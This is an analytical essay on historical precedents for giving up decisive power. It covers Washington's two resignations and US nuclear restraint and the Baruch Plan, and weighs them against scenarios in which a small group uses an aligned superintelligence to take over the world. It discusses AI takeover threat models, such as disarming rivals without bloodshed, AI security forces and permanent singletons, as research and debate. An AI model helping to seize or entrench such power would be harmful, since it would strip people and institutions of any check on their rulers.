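# Historical precedents for and against the voluntary surrender of decisive power

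## The question, and how to test a historical comparison

Decisive power is power over a country or the world that no one else can check or reverse. Few people who held anything like it have given it up willingly. The best-known apparent exception is George Washington, who resigned his command of the army in 1783 and, as president, declined to seek a third term and left office in 1797. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up such cases because some of them expect a company or a government to build a superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. They think its developers may align it to the few people in charge, so that it reliably does what those people intend. The question is whether those people would hand power back to democratic institutions that could then overrule them. Optimists cite Washington and American restraint between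 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, while skeptics cite coups and rulers who made themselves irremovable.

### How a small group could come to hold decisive power

*AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how an AI project could gain decisive power. Suppose a project builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can, and knows how to align it. Somebody must then decide whose wishes, or which written rules, the system follows. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say, including where the rules are unclear or need changing. If AGI speeds up AI research enough to yield superintelligence soon afterwards (an "intelligence explosion"), the project pulls ahead of everyone else. Unless others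 check it quickly, it gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

Forethought's examples include automating more than 99 percent of the economy, raising an army very fast, disarming other military powers without bloodshed and stopping anyone else from building superintelligence. The project could still give power back, for instance by publishing the model or giving its weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) to political leaders, but that "would be the project's choice".

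Forethought labels the note work in progress and calls the illustrations speculative. The argument also holds only if progress is fast, lasts, and does not rely on anyone outside the project, since outsiders could refuse to cooperate. A government can watch a company on its territory and seize it. Other countries can threaten war against a national project, or withhold parts that chipmakers need. A consortium of governments would have less to fear from such threats, yet Forethought leans towards a consortium of democracies, because its members could oppose any one of them that turned authoritarian. In a private company the danger starts with the chief executive, who nominally answers to a board but might outwit it, collude with it or ignore it.

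A project that kept its advantage could form a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, so handing back power need not restore a world of rival states. Unlike every past regime, a singleton would have no outside world. Bostrom observed that when a state goes bad today, rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better-run countries give its reformers a model. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

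### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is the best-known story in which a small group reaches this position. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. In the other, the "slowdown" ending, the US government merges the country's leading AI companies into a fictional project called OpenBrain. An Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, ends up controlling an aligned superintelligence. According to the scenario's short summary, the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world, but the summary doesn't explain why.

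In the full scenario, the committee must decide in March 2028 who may use its AI as a campaign adviser, and it gives both major parties equal access. *AI 2027* attributes this to the idealism of some members and to the implicit threat of whistleblowing, since Congress, the courts and the public would react badly to a committee that picked the next president. Earlier in the scenario, some people who could have seized power also held back because they had scruples, and others because they feared that their allies or the AIs would betray them.

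These are reasons to keep an election fair, but they don't explain a surrender of power, because the committee still controls the AI after the vote. When the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control it instead, the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election.

Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss the surrender itself near the end, under the heading "So who rules the future?" They think the arrangement cannot last because people would come to understand how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give way or use its AI to end democracy. They write that "both futures are plausible" and do not take the question further.

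They suggest that the committee might give up power because some members may want it widely spread and could alert the press or Congress. If the committee split, the AIs would not all serve one side, and Congress could regain real influence. Control might then spread from the committee to Congress and then to the public. Against this, some powerful people have no scruples, and others have old misdeeds that a more open order might expose. Superintelligence might also offer them a bloodless and almost risk-free route to permanent rule that even looks democratic. The hopeful outcome therefore depends on a divided committee, and in a closing note they attribute the ending as a whole partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles".

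Kokotajlo's team does not recommend this route. In its 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the plan, stress that it distributes the technology's power widely and keeps the process reversible. They describe the earlier scenario as ending in extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power", a bleaker reading than its text, which leaves the question open. Axios' *First look* (2026) listed concentrated AI power among the problems that the team argues a slower timeline would reduce.

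### Three acts and four questions

The fair election in *AI 2027* is easy to mistake for a surrender of power, and the wider debate often makes the same mistake with historical cases. It runs together three acts:

- Handing over power one holds. Afterwards someone else can overrule the giver, as Congress could overrule Washington once he had resigned his command.
- Declining to use an advantage. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, but the bombs stayed in American hands and a president could have decided otherwise the next day.
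- Offering to share an advantage on conditions, as the American government did in 1946 when it proposed international control of atomic energy. Until the other side accepts, the party making the offer has given up nothing, and it may have set terms that it expects the other side to refuse.

Only a handover of power would settle who rules after superintelligence. If a committee keeps its advantage but declines to use it, everyone else still depends on what it decides next.

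AI also complicates the handover, because a project that gives its weights to political leaders can keep a copy and the computers to run it, whereas an officer who resigns a command no longer has it. The project would then have ended its monopoly without necessarily becoming answerable to anyone. If the leaders who receive the weights are few and unchecked, power has only moved from one small group to another.

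To find out how far a precedent resembles the situation that *AI 2027* describes, one can put the same four questions to each case.

1. Was the power decisive? If rivals, creditors or a restless army could check the holder, the holder had less to give up than the story suggests.
2. Was giving it up chosen, or was it forced or cheap? Someone who is about to lose power anyway, or who expects to keep most of its benefits, is a poor guide to someone who could keep all of it at no cost.
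3. On whom did the holder depend? Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, workers or taxpayers, and these people could refuse. *AI 2027* describes a dictator with a loyal AI security service and AI administrators, who could discard even the allies who helped him to power. A surrender that dependence explains is weak evidence about him.
4. Was there a receiving institution, and did the result last? A congress, a new state or an international agency has to be able to take the power and then to hold it against the giver. Forethought would settle part of this in advance, with an interim charter for the AI project and a binding commitment to renegotiate it after some years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

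Dependence deserves the most weight of the four, because superintelligence would change it most. A general may give up command partly because his troops might not follow him against the legislature, and an obedient robot army would remove that reason.

### Whether history counts at all

All of this assumes that we can learn something about future rulers from past ones. In August 2026, Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it published a debate on how dangerous it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk write, after the two had exchanged and revised their statements in private for about ten rounds. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI, or that it follow human morality rather than anyone's orders. If neither happens, Herd thinks one controller would be less dangerous than many people with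 AI that can invent weapons and still better AI, while cousin_it would rather many people had it.

cousin_it expects terrible outcomes from a few overlords, and he argues from the record. Usually, he writes, subjects fared worse when power over them was more absolute and less accountable. His best evidence compares one ruler's conduct towards two populations: Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The king's character cannot explain that difference. The gap in power could, although so could the profits from Congolese rubber, and cousin_it accepts that an overlord with AI would not need anyone's labour. He answers that the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either.

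According to cousin_it, an overlord rich enough to easily spare something for everyone could still choose to create new beings more to his taste instead of helping existing people. A well-meaning overlord could still impose his religion or ideology on everyone else. He would also pick an AI that agreed with him, and his moral sense might drift with nobody to correct it. If several overlords competed, the winners would probably be those who cared least about ordinary people.

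*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd 2026), a longer companion piece on artificial superintelligence (ASI), denies that the historical record applies. Herd argues that no ruler has ever been secure, that most monarchs risked death or torture if they lost power, and that competition for power made them worse. He attributes many deaths under dictators to ignorance and flattery. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later output. Herd attributes other atrocities to greed, including those committed for Leopold's rubber and Native Americans' land.

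A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, honest advice on request and more wealth than he could use. Most people wish others more good than harm, so Herd expects such a ruler to treat people well and to become a better person over decades of reflection. He writes that secure power "probably purifies". He puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of very bad ones at 1 to 10 percent.

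The support for those figures is thin, as Herd largely concedes. He calls the psychological evidence indirect and says that everything he knows about late Russian serfdom, his most developed historical example, comes from asking AI models. One reader mocked the argument as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and objected that people who hurt others for a small gain are what we mean by bad people. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive and that ordinary empathy would then be enough. That may be true, but abundance does less to remove the wish for admiration or for a society built on one's own beliefs, and Herd counts a ruler's appetite for adulation among the risks.

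Herd's premise about security is harder to dismiss. But if insecurity makes past tyrants weak evidence about a secure ruler, it also weakens the optimists' precedents, because Washington and other rulers who stepped down needed soldiers, lenders and allies too.

Herd's prediction also concerns a person who holds power for as long as they want and rules well, not one who hands it back. He thinks it would be much better if a democratic process directed the people in control, but he gives no reason to expect them to set one up. He doubts that a secure ruler would commit to any fixed future path, because a commitment gives up freedom. Submitting to an institution that can overrule you is about as large a commitment as a ruler can make, so by Herd's reasoning it should be rare.

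The philosopher Simon Friederich argues, with hardly any history, that over time someone would almost certainly abuse the power of aligned AI catastrophically, and that the result could be extinction or permanent dystopia. An aligned AI tries to do whatever its operators want, and so makes them enormously powerful. Friederich borrows Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which pass once a change is complete, and state risks, which last as long as a state of affairs does. AI that pursues goals its makers never intended is mainly a transition risk, since the danger falls away once developers learn to align their systems. Aligned AI is mainly a state risk, because although its first operators may use it to end poverty, their intentions can change and new operators can replace them.

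Friederich attaches no numbers to this, but the same reasoning applies to any persistent risk. If the chance of catastrophic abuse is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At one percent a year, that chance is about 37 percent after a century and less than one in 20,000 after a millennium. The conclusion depends on the risk not dying away. If the risk began at one percent and halved every year, the total would never reach two percent. Herd expects something closer to this second case because he imagines one secure ruler who keeps improving, whereas Friederich expects changes of heart and changes of operator.

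Friederich argues that legal limits on who may use the AI would not solve the problem, because an AI aligned with a political leader resembles an army that puts the leader's intentions above the law. He also thinks that persuading operators to give up control once they have it may be "very hard, perhaps impossible". He would therefore have democracies avoid AI that obeys particular people and build systems that resist capture by anyone, with academic freedom and constitutional courts as rough models. He cites no historical case to support the claim that operators would refuse to give up control. Washington is the first counterexample that optimists cite.

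## George Washington's two resignations

On 23 December 1783, with the War of Independence won, Washington returned his commission as commander-in-chief of the Continental Army to Congress and went home to Mount Vernon, his Virginia plantation. He really did hand over power, both then and when he left the presidency in March 1797. How much power he gave up is less clear, and for 1783 the answer depends on which month of that year is considered.

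### The officers at Newburgh

In March 1783 about 10,000 soldiers, most of the army, were in winter quarters around Newburgh on the Hudson River. David Head's *A Crisis of Peace* recounts that for eight years they had been paid irregularly, in notes and cash that had lost nearly all their value. Congress had promised the officers pensions in 1780, but it could not tax and could only ask the states for money. According to Mount Vernon's *Newburgh Conspiracy*, the states had still not sent enough to fund the pensions.

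On 10 March an anonymous address circulated in the camp. Major John Armstrong, an aide to Washington's former rival General Horatio Gates, had written it to urge the officers to send Congress an ultimatum. The army could refuse to disband if peace came, or leave the country undefended if the war went on.

Washington forbade the meeting that Armstrong had called for the next day, set another for 15 March and let the officers think he would stay away. He came anyway and condemned the address as a call to mutiny. History Carper's *The Continental Army, Chapter VII* (1982) describes him fumbling through his first paragraph, putting on glasses and murmuring that he had grown grey in his country's service and was now going blind. Some of the officers wept, and they adopted a mild petition. A week later Congress agreed to give them five years' full pay instead of the pensions.

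Historians still disagree about how close the Newburgh affair came to a coup. Head doubts that "conspiracy" is the right word, because it assumes that politicians in Philadelphia and angry officers jointly planned to use or threaten force. Armstrong later told Gates that he had wanted an "Association with the other public Creditors", which sounds more like pressure over a debt than a plan to rule. He also wrote that the plotters had not meant to consult Washington until later.

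Alexander Hamilton, Washington's former aide and by then a member of Congress, had urged him to use the army's anger to press for a stronger national government, which Washington also wanted. In his *Letter from George Washington to Alexander Hamilton* of 31 March, Washington blamed the length of the war on Congress's "want of Powers" and claimed that nobody felt the need for reform more than he did. Yet he had already told Hamilton, in words quoted in the introduction to Washington's *The Newburgh Address*, that he meant to rescue his officers from "a gulf of civil horror". His refusal to use the army's anger to get a government he badly wanted is better evidence of restraint than the ceremony in December.

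### Could he have ruled?

Washington's contemporaries widely believed he could have become king or dictator, the historian Gordon Wood wrote in VQR in 1992. Jefferson said the "moderation and virtue of a single character" had probably kept the revolution from ending in the loss of the liberty it was fought for.

Hamilton disagreed on practical grounds. He told Washington on 25 March that an army that tried to get justice by force would "moulder by its own weight", because it had no means of keeping together and the soldiers would abandon their officers. He had some reason to exaggerate, since he was by then advising moderation. But he also admitted that if force could work, he would "almost wish to see it employed", so he hardly wanted to find it hopeless.

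Taking over Congress would have gained Washington little, because Congress had no revenue and the real power lay with thirteen states, each with its own government and militia. He would have had to make those states pay for the army that was coercing them, while British troops still held New York City.

His hold on the officers was not secure either. The February 1783 *Memorandum on Conversation Regarding the Continental Army* reports that his dislike of unlawful proceedings was making him unpopular and that some people wanted another general to lead the army's campaign for its pay. Officers who were ready to replace him for being too law-abiding might have followed him into a coup, but they might equally have dropped him when the money did not come.

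By the time Washington resigned before Congress in December, he had little army left to misuse. Congress ordered the men home in May, and he began sending them on leave in June. He later told General Henry Knox to discharge all but 500 infantry and 100 artillerymen before winter. He could have delayed in the spring, when he had thousands of men and Congress had left the timing of their leave to him, but he chose to let them go.

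Oliver Cromwell is the usual contrast. Wood lists him among the victorious commanders who sought political rewards to match their military success. In April 1653, after winning England's civil wars, Cromwell brought soldiers into the House of Commons and dissolved the parliament he had served. That December he became Lord Protector, and he ruled until his death in 1658. Washington's character deserves some of the credit it gets from this comparison, but Cromwell was also better placed to take power, with a standing army supported by national taxes and only one parliament to remove. Even so, his regime depended on the army's loyalty, which his son could not keep, and the monarchy returned in 1660.

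On the first of the four questions, Washington's power in 1783 was not decisive. He might have started a civil war, but he had little prospect of governing the country afterwards. On the third, he depended on soldiers who wanted to go home and on states that would not pay them. The AI security forces in *AI 2027* would not be owed wages or have farms to return to.

Washington surrendered his command to a weak Congress. In his *Resignation Address*, he told Congress that he had come to "surrender into their hands the trust committed to me". Congress had granted him his power and was taking it back. Its reply, which appears in the American Revolution Institute's *United States Congress to George Washington* (2021), praised him for "invariably regarding the rights of the civil power". But Congress could barely maintain an army. In June 1784 it discharged all the remaining soldiers except 80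 caretakers at two forts, then asked four states to raise 700 men for a year. A new constitution replaced this system of government within six years, but civilian control of the army continued.

### What he stood to gain

Washington lost little by resigning and gained a great deal of fame. People compared him to Cincinnatus, whom McDonald's *Cincinnatus Reborn* identifies as a Roman statesman of the fifth century BC. The Romans gave Cincinnatus almost unlimited power in wartime, and he went back to his farm after a swift victory. The surviving Roman accounts were written centuries later, so his story is better evidence of what later republicans admired than of what early Roman commanders did.

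Wood argues that Washington knew exactly what effect his resignation would have and spent the rest of his life protecting the reputation it gave him. When Virginia presented him with 150 shares in two canal companies, he wrote to Jefferson, Lafayette and several others to ask how accepting them would look. He had long dreamed of making a fortune from such canals, but he eventually gave the shares to a college.

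The fame also brought him back to power. Hillman, in *Resignation of Military Commission*, calls it ironic that the respect Washington earned by retiring kept him from staying retired. The Constitutional Convention unanimously chose him to preside in 1787, and he was unanimously elected president in 1789. According to Wood, the delegates made the presidency so strong because they expected Washington to be the first president.

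Washington seems to have wanted honour when he resigned in 1783, and he lived among people who gave the highest honour to a general who went home. He probably wasn't resigning to gain power later. The presidency did not yet exist, and he withdrew so completely that he even left his parish vestry. When friends wanted him at the Constitutional Convention, he worried that going would break his promise to stay out of public life.

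A ruler who needed nobody's help might still want to be admired. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd expects that most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy, and he thinks that forced admiration loses much of its appeal. But a ruler can also hope to be a hero for governing well. Washington's contemporaries admired him for leaving, and a ruler who wanted to stay could seek out people who admire other things.

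### Leaving the presidency

The second resignation was less dramatic, but Washington chose it more freely. The Constitution set no limit on terms, and Wood writes that most people assumed he might be president for life, as a kind of elected monarch, and that some were relieved he had no heirs. He had wanted to leave in 1792, but his advisers persuaded him that the new government was not yet secure, and by 1796 nobody could change his mind.

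When Washington left the presidency, he gave up an office he could very likely have kept, but it did not give him decisive power. Congress controlled the money, the Senate had to approve treaties, and he would have needed to win another election. By 1799 he doubted that a candidate's personal standing still swayed voters. When Federalists, the party he had come to favour, asked him to run again, he answered that he would not win one vote from the other side, whose supporters would back a broomstick if the party called it a "true son of Liberty". He had also wanted to go home, which made leaving easier for him than it would have been for a more ambitious man.

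Washington handed power to a far stronger institution this time. John Adams took over a working presidency, and no one served more than two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. The two-term limit became law in 1951. Washington did return to public life in 1798, when Federalists feared a French invasion and Adams put him in command of the army. Wood describes him intriguing against Adams and interfering with Adams's cabinet. The invasion never came, and Washington went home again. Adams had withstood interference from a predecessor with enormous prestige, which the Congress of 1783 never had to do.

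### What George III said

In the best-known tribute to Washington, King George III supposedly said that if Washington gave up power, he would be "the greatest man in the world". The Library of Congress's *George Washington, "The Greatest Man in the World"* (2022) traces the remark to Benjamin West, an American painter at the king's court, who told at least two versions of the story.

In May 1797 West told Rufus King, the American minister in London, that George III had called Washington "the greatest character of the age". In this version the king was responding to Washington's retirement from the presidency. Washington's earlier retirement from the army had affected the king, but he had said nothing to West about it.

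In December 1799 West told the diarist Joseph Farington the more famous version, which he set in the summer of 1782. The king asked what Washington would do if America became independent. West guessed that Washington would retire to private life, and the king replied that this would make Washington the greatest man in the world. If West's date is right, the king was making a prediction more than a year before the first resignation.

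Both accounts are secondhand, and Farington heard his 17 years after the event. The Library of Congress suggests that West may have combined several conversations, but it sees no real doubt about the king's admiration. A letter from the painter John Trumbull, which Wood quotes, is better evidence of how people reacted to the 1783 resignation. Trumbull wrote from London in 1784 that it had astonished people there, who would sooner "convulse the empire" to get more power than give up what they had.

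### Washington in the AI debate

Few writers on AI have made much use of Washington, although he is an obvious example for an optimist. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has used him most clearly. In 2026 he argued that people who gather power for a good cause should first ask whether they can defend it against corruption and enemies. He had in mind partly the AI safety movement, which he had helped to build and sometimes considered leaving. His warnings included Marcus Aurelius, whose empire passed to his disastrous son Commodus. His example of success was Washington, who traded direct power for a system that could defend his principles for much longer than he could.

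Habryka was writing about the end of Washington's presidency, though he attached to it the "greatest man" remark that West had dated to 1782. His argument fits that resignation well but fits the 1783 resignation poorly, because the system that would defend Washington's principles did not exist yet.

The argument also relies on Washington being mortal. He died in 1799, and anything he wanted to last depended on other people. Herd points out that ageing has limited every ruler's power so far. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence might live much longer, or could tell the AI to keep enforcing his principles after his death. He would then have less reason to build institutions that could overrule him.

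One commenter objected that Habryka relied too heavily on the example, because giving up power was central to what Washington stood for. This seems right, and it makes the precedent much narrower. Washington fought for a republic, so ruling for life would have damaged his own cause. But someone who took control of superintelligence to cure diseases, or to stop anyone else from building it, could stay in charge without betraying that aim, and might decide that leaving would endanger it.

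### Why the story is famous

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more general problem in an online discussion of whether power corrupts. He observed that once people know many give in to a temptation, they like to collect stories of times they resisted it themselves. A leader may have dozens of such stories and still be abusing his power. Cromwell could say that he refused the crown when Parliament offered it to him in 1657, but he continued to rule as Lord Protector.

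Washington really did give up power, but his story became famous because such resignations were rare, which also makes it a poor guide to what usually happens. The Londoners Trumbull described were astonished because they knew of so few victorious generals who had gone home. To estimate how likely a handover is, one would have to count how many of the people who held comparable power gave it up, because a list of celebrated resignations leaves out nearly all the people who stayed.

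Hanson's opponent in the discussion replied that we should praise the behaviour we want to encourage, though he would not trust anyone with absolute power because of a few anecdotes. Washington's life supports both points. He grew up with stories of Roman virtue, and he saw Joseph Addison's play about the republican hero Cato so often that he worked its lines into his letters. These stories were not reliable evidence of how generals usually behave, but they probably helped lead him to act differently.

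## The American nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 1949. Elon Musk gave an optimistic view of those four years on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, saying that the United States "could have taken over everything and it didn't" (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He thought it could have done so without losing soldiers, and pointed out that it helped rebuild Europe and Japan instead. He was comparing how nations behave while discussing the risk of war with China. Others have since applied his point to AI to suggest that whoever gets superintelligence first might also leave everyone else alone.

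### Bombs, bombers and the Harmon report

Very few people knew at the time how many atomic bombs America had. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). The Department of Energy (1993) eventually released the totals. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, an independent count by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gives higher numbers.

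| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

In September 1945 air force planners asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought that excessive. The stockpile did not reach even the lower figure until 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the early bombs were stored in pieces, that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and that as late as 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. Many major Soviet cities were out of the bombers' reach unless allies lent their airfields, according to the newsletter article *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot*.

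In May 1949 a committee of six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union could achieve. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) assessed the opening phase of Trojan, the war plan at the time, which called for attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target and left the likelihood of that to another study.

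Even so, they expected the Soviet Union to lose only 30 to 40 percent of its industrial capacity, and not permanently. The attack might kill as many as 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties, but it would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its hold on the population. Most Soviet citizens would resent America and want to fight harder. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow them later.

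Harmon and colleagues still called the advantages of using the bomb early in a war "transcending" and wanted as many bombs as possible ready for delivery. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed with the report, but regarded its psychological predictions as only informed opinion. The committee had studied a war that the Soviet Union started. A surprise American attack might have done more damage, although before 1949 America would have had far fewer bombs to use in one. America could have devastated Soviet cities, but it had little prospect of controlling the Soviet Union afterwards, let alone of taking over the world without losing soldiers.

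In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote, more carefully than Musk, that the United States may have had a decisive advantage or been able to gain one, for instance by building bombs as fast as it could and then threatening any country that tried to make its own. Instead, the United States demobilised. *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), an article in a West Point journal, reports that the planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, with only $15 billion planned for 1947.

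America showed restraint partly by choosing not to build the means of conquest, an easy choice for a democracy that wanted its soldiers home. American leaders also didn't know how long their monopoly would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that predictions of a Soviet bomb ranged from two years to 20 years to never.

### Who called for war

A preventive war is one started to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. The historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread among American military planners, though leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans prided themselves on never striking first. Groves was more open, writing in 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's bomb programme before it got far. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze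 Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany.

Bostrom names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann as prominent supporters of launching or threatening a first strike. Russell, unlike von Neumann, hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into joining a world government that would prevent a far worse war between two nuclear powers. Scholars disagree about whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat whose purpose was to avoid war. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war. Much of the dispute is about the label, since someone who makes a threat must either carry it out or back down if the other side refuses. In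 1947, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs with which to carry out such a threat.

Von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, expected war with the Soviet Union and wanted to fight it early. In his best-known remark, he asked people who would bomb the Russians tomorrow why they would not do it today. Life magazine printed this in 1957, after his death, and writers usually date it to 1950, when the monopoly was already over. By then, as TIME's *Background For War* (1950) summarised it, the case for war was that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater.

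### Why Truman held back

President Harry Truman, the only person to have ordered the use of atomic bombs in war, came to hate them. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein argues that Truman probably believed Hiroshima was a military base until two days after the attack, and that nobody warned him about Nagasaki. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered the military to stop the atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

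Truman later gave the stockpile to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but the military kept asking for it. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes the main confrontation, in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, backed by all the service chiefs, argued that divided control could be fatal if the Soviet Union attacked by surprise. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused to give the military custody.

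This is good evidence of restraint, because Truman resisted his whole military leadership during a crisis. But he kept the bomb from his generals without giving up his own power to use it. In September 1948 he tacitly approved NSC-30, a policy that left the decision to the president alone, and he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb but would if necessary. He also kept enlarging the stockpile and later authorised the hydrogen bomb. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, recounts that Truman transferred a few bombs to the military during the Korean War. Wellerstein sees this as part of an unspoken bargain that let Truman dismiss the popular General Douglas MacArthur.

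Truman's horror at mass killing and America's military weakness both discouraged a preventive war, so it is hard to tell whether either alone would have prevented one. Truman also depended on bomber crews, allied airfields and funding from Congress. The leader of a project with superintelligence might share his horror and still take over, if the AI made it possible to do so without killing anyone.

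### What superintelligence would change

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why people who could seize control of the world might not try. The first is risk aversion. Few people would bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and few governments would bet all their territory on a small chance of gaining much more. People also follow moral rules regardless of the payoff, and they hesitate to do things they can't undo because revolutions often disappoint the people who start them.

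Plotters also have trouble trusting one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could shut out the remaining 25, so each of the 60 has some reason to keep the existing rules. Finally, trying to conquer the world by nuclear war would have been horrific even for the side that had all the bombs.

Bostrom's main concern is an AI that acts for itself. It might care as much about its billionth planet as its first, foresee the results of its actions better than people can, and have no fellow plotters to fear. On the committee in *AI 2027*, by contrast, people would still make the decisions, and they would keep their scruples and their suspicion of one another. But an obedient superintelligence would give them better forecasts and, above all, could let them take over with little effort or harm. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm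 all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone. He thinks such a country would be much more tempted to strike first.

Shulman and Armstrong, two researchers on AI risk, argued in 2011 that in an intelligence explosion, a rival a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. The leader might then disarm even nuclear-armed rivals and secure its monopoly with far less money and far fewer deaths than the United States would have needed to keep its nuclear monopoly. A lead of some months is plausible, since the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American nuclear test even with spies inside the project, and Britain took seven despite having taken part in it.

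An AI project would also avoid the production bottleneck that kept the American stockpile so small two years after Hiroshima. It could copy a finished AI onto as many computers as it had, although it would still need factories to turn the AI's designs into weapons. If Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom are right, American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of how a power holder would act if it could take over quickly and without bloodshed.

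### The offer to share the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered, on certain conditions, to give up its nuclear monopoly. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to scientists. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before an arms race began. That September the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

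In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-in-command, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. A panel of consultants led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer worked out the details. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the committee finished in March, rejected inspection as the main safeguard because it would have required a great many inspectors, and good scientists would not have wanted the detective work.

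The report proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the panel wrongly believed nobody could turn into weapons. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system broke down, no country would start far ahead of the rest. The United States would keep making bombs until the authority existed and then transfer its weapons, materials and factories in stages.

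Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN's new atomic energy commission. Baruch changed the plan in several ways before he did so in June 1946:

- **Ownership.** Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium, and the authority would own or manage only the activities that threatened world security.
- **Penalties.** Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
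- **The veto.** The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not block its own punishment.
- **The order of steps.** The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while American disarmament would come at the end.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the last of these a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets at the start while the United States gave up very little, so the United States could have stopped partway, kept its bombs and known more about its rival. Zaidi and Dafoe think the public fight over the formal veto mattered much less, since the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war.

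On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would punish violations under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. America would have had to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union afterwards. Neither side conceded enough for a deal, and both kept working on bombs during the talks. When the UN commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

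### Was the offer sincere?

Some of the people behind the offer were sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed their plan could work, and they call this a rare moment when influential people in the state with the monopoly seriously considered giving it up. Baruch's harder terms can also be explained without assuming bad faith, since a country that hands over its bombs before it knows what its rival has could end up at the rival's mercy. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

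Baruch seems to have wanted to look like the plan's author rather than a messenger, and the historian Shane Maddock has suggested that he designed it as propaganda. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost any hope of agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating only for show. Historians say much the same of the Soviet government, which probably also wanted to learn about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any one of several causes, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, would have been enough to make the talks fail.

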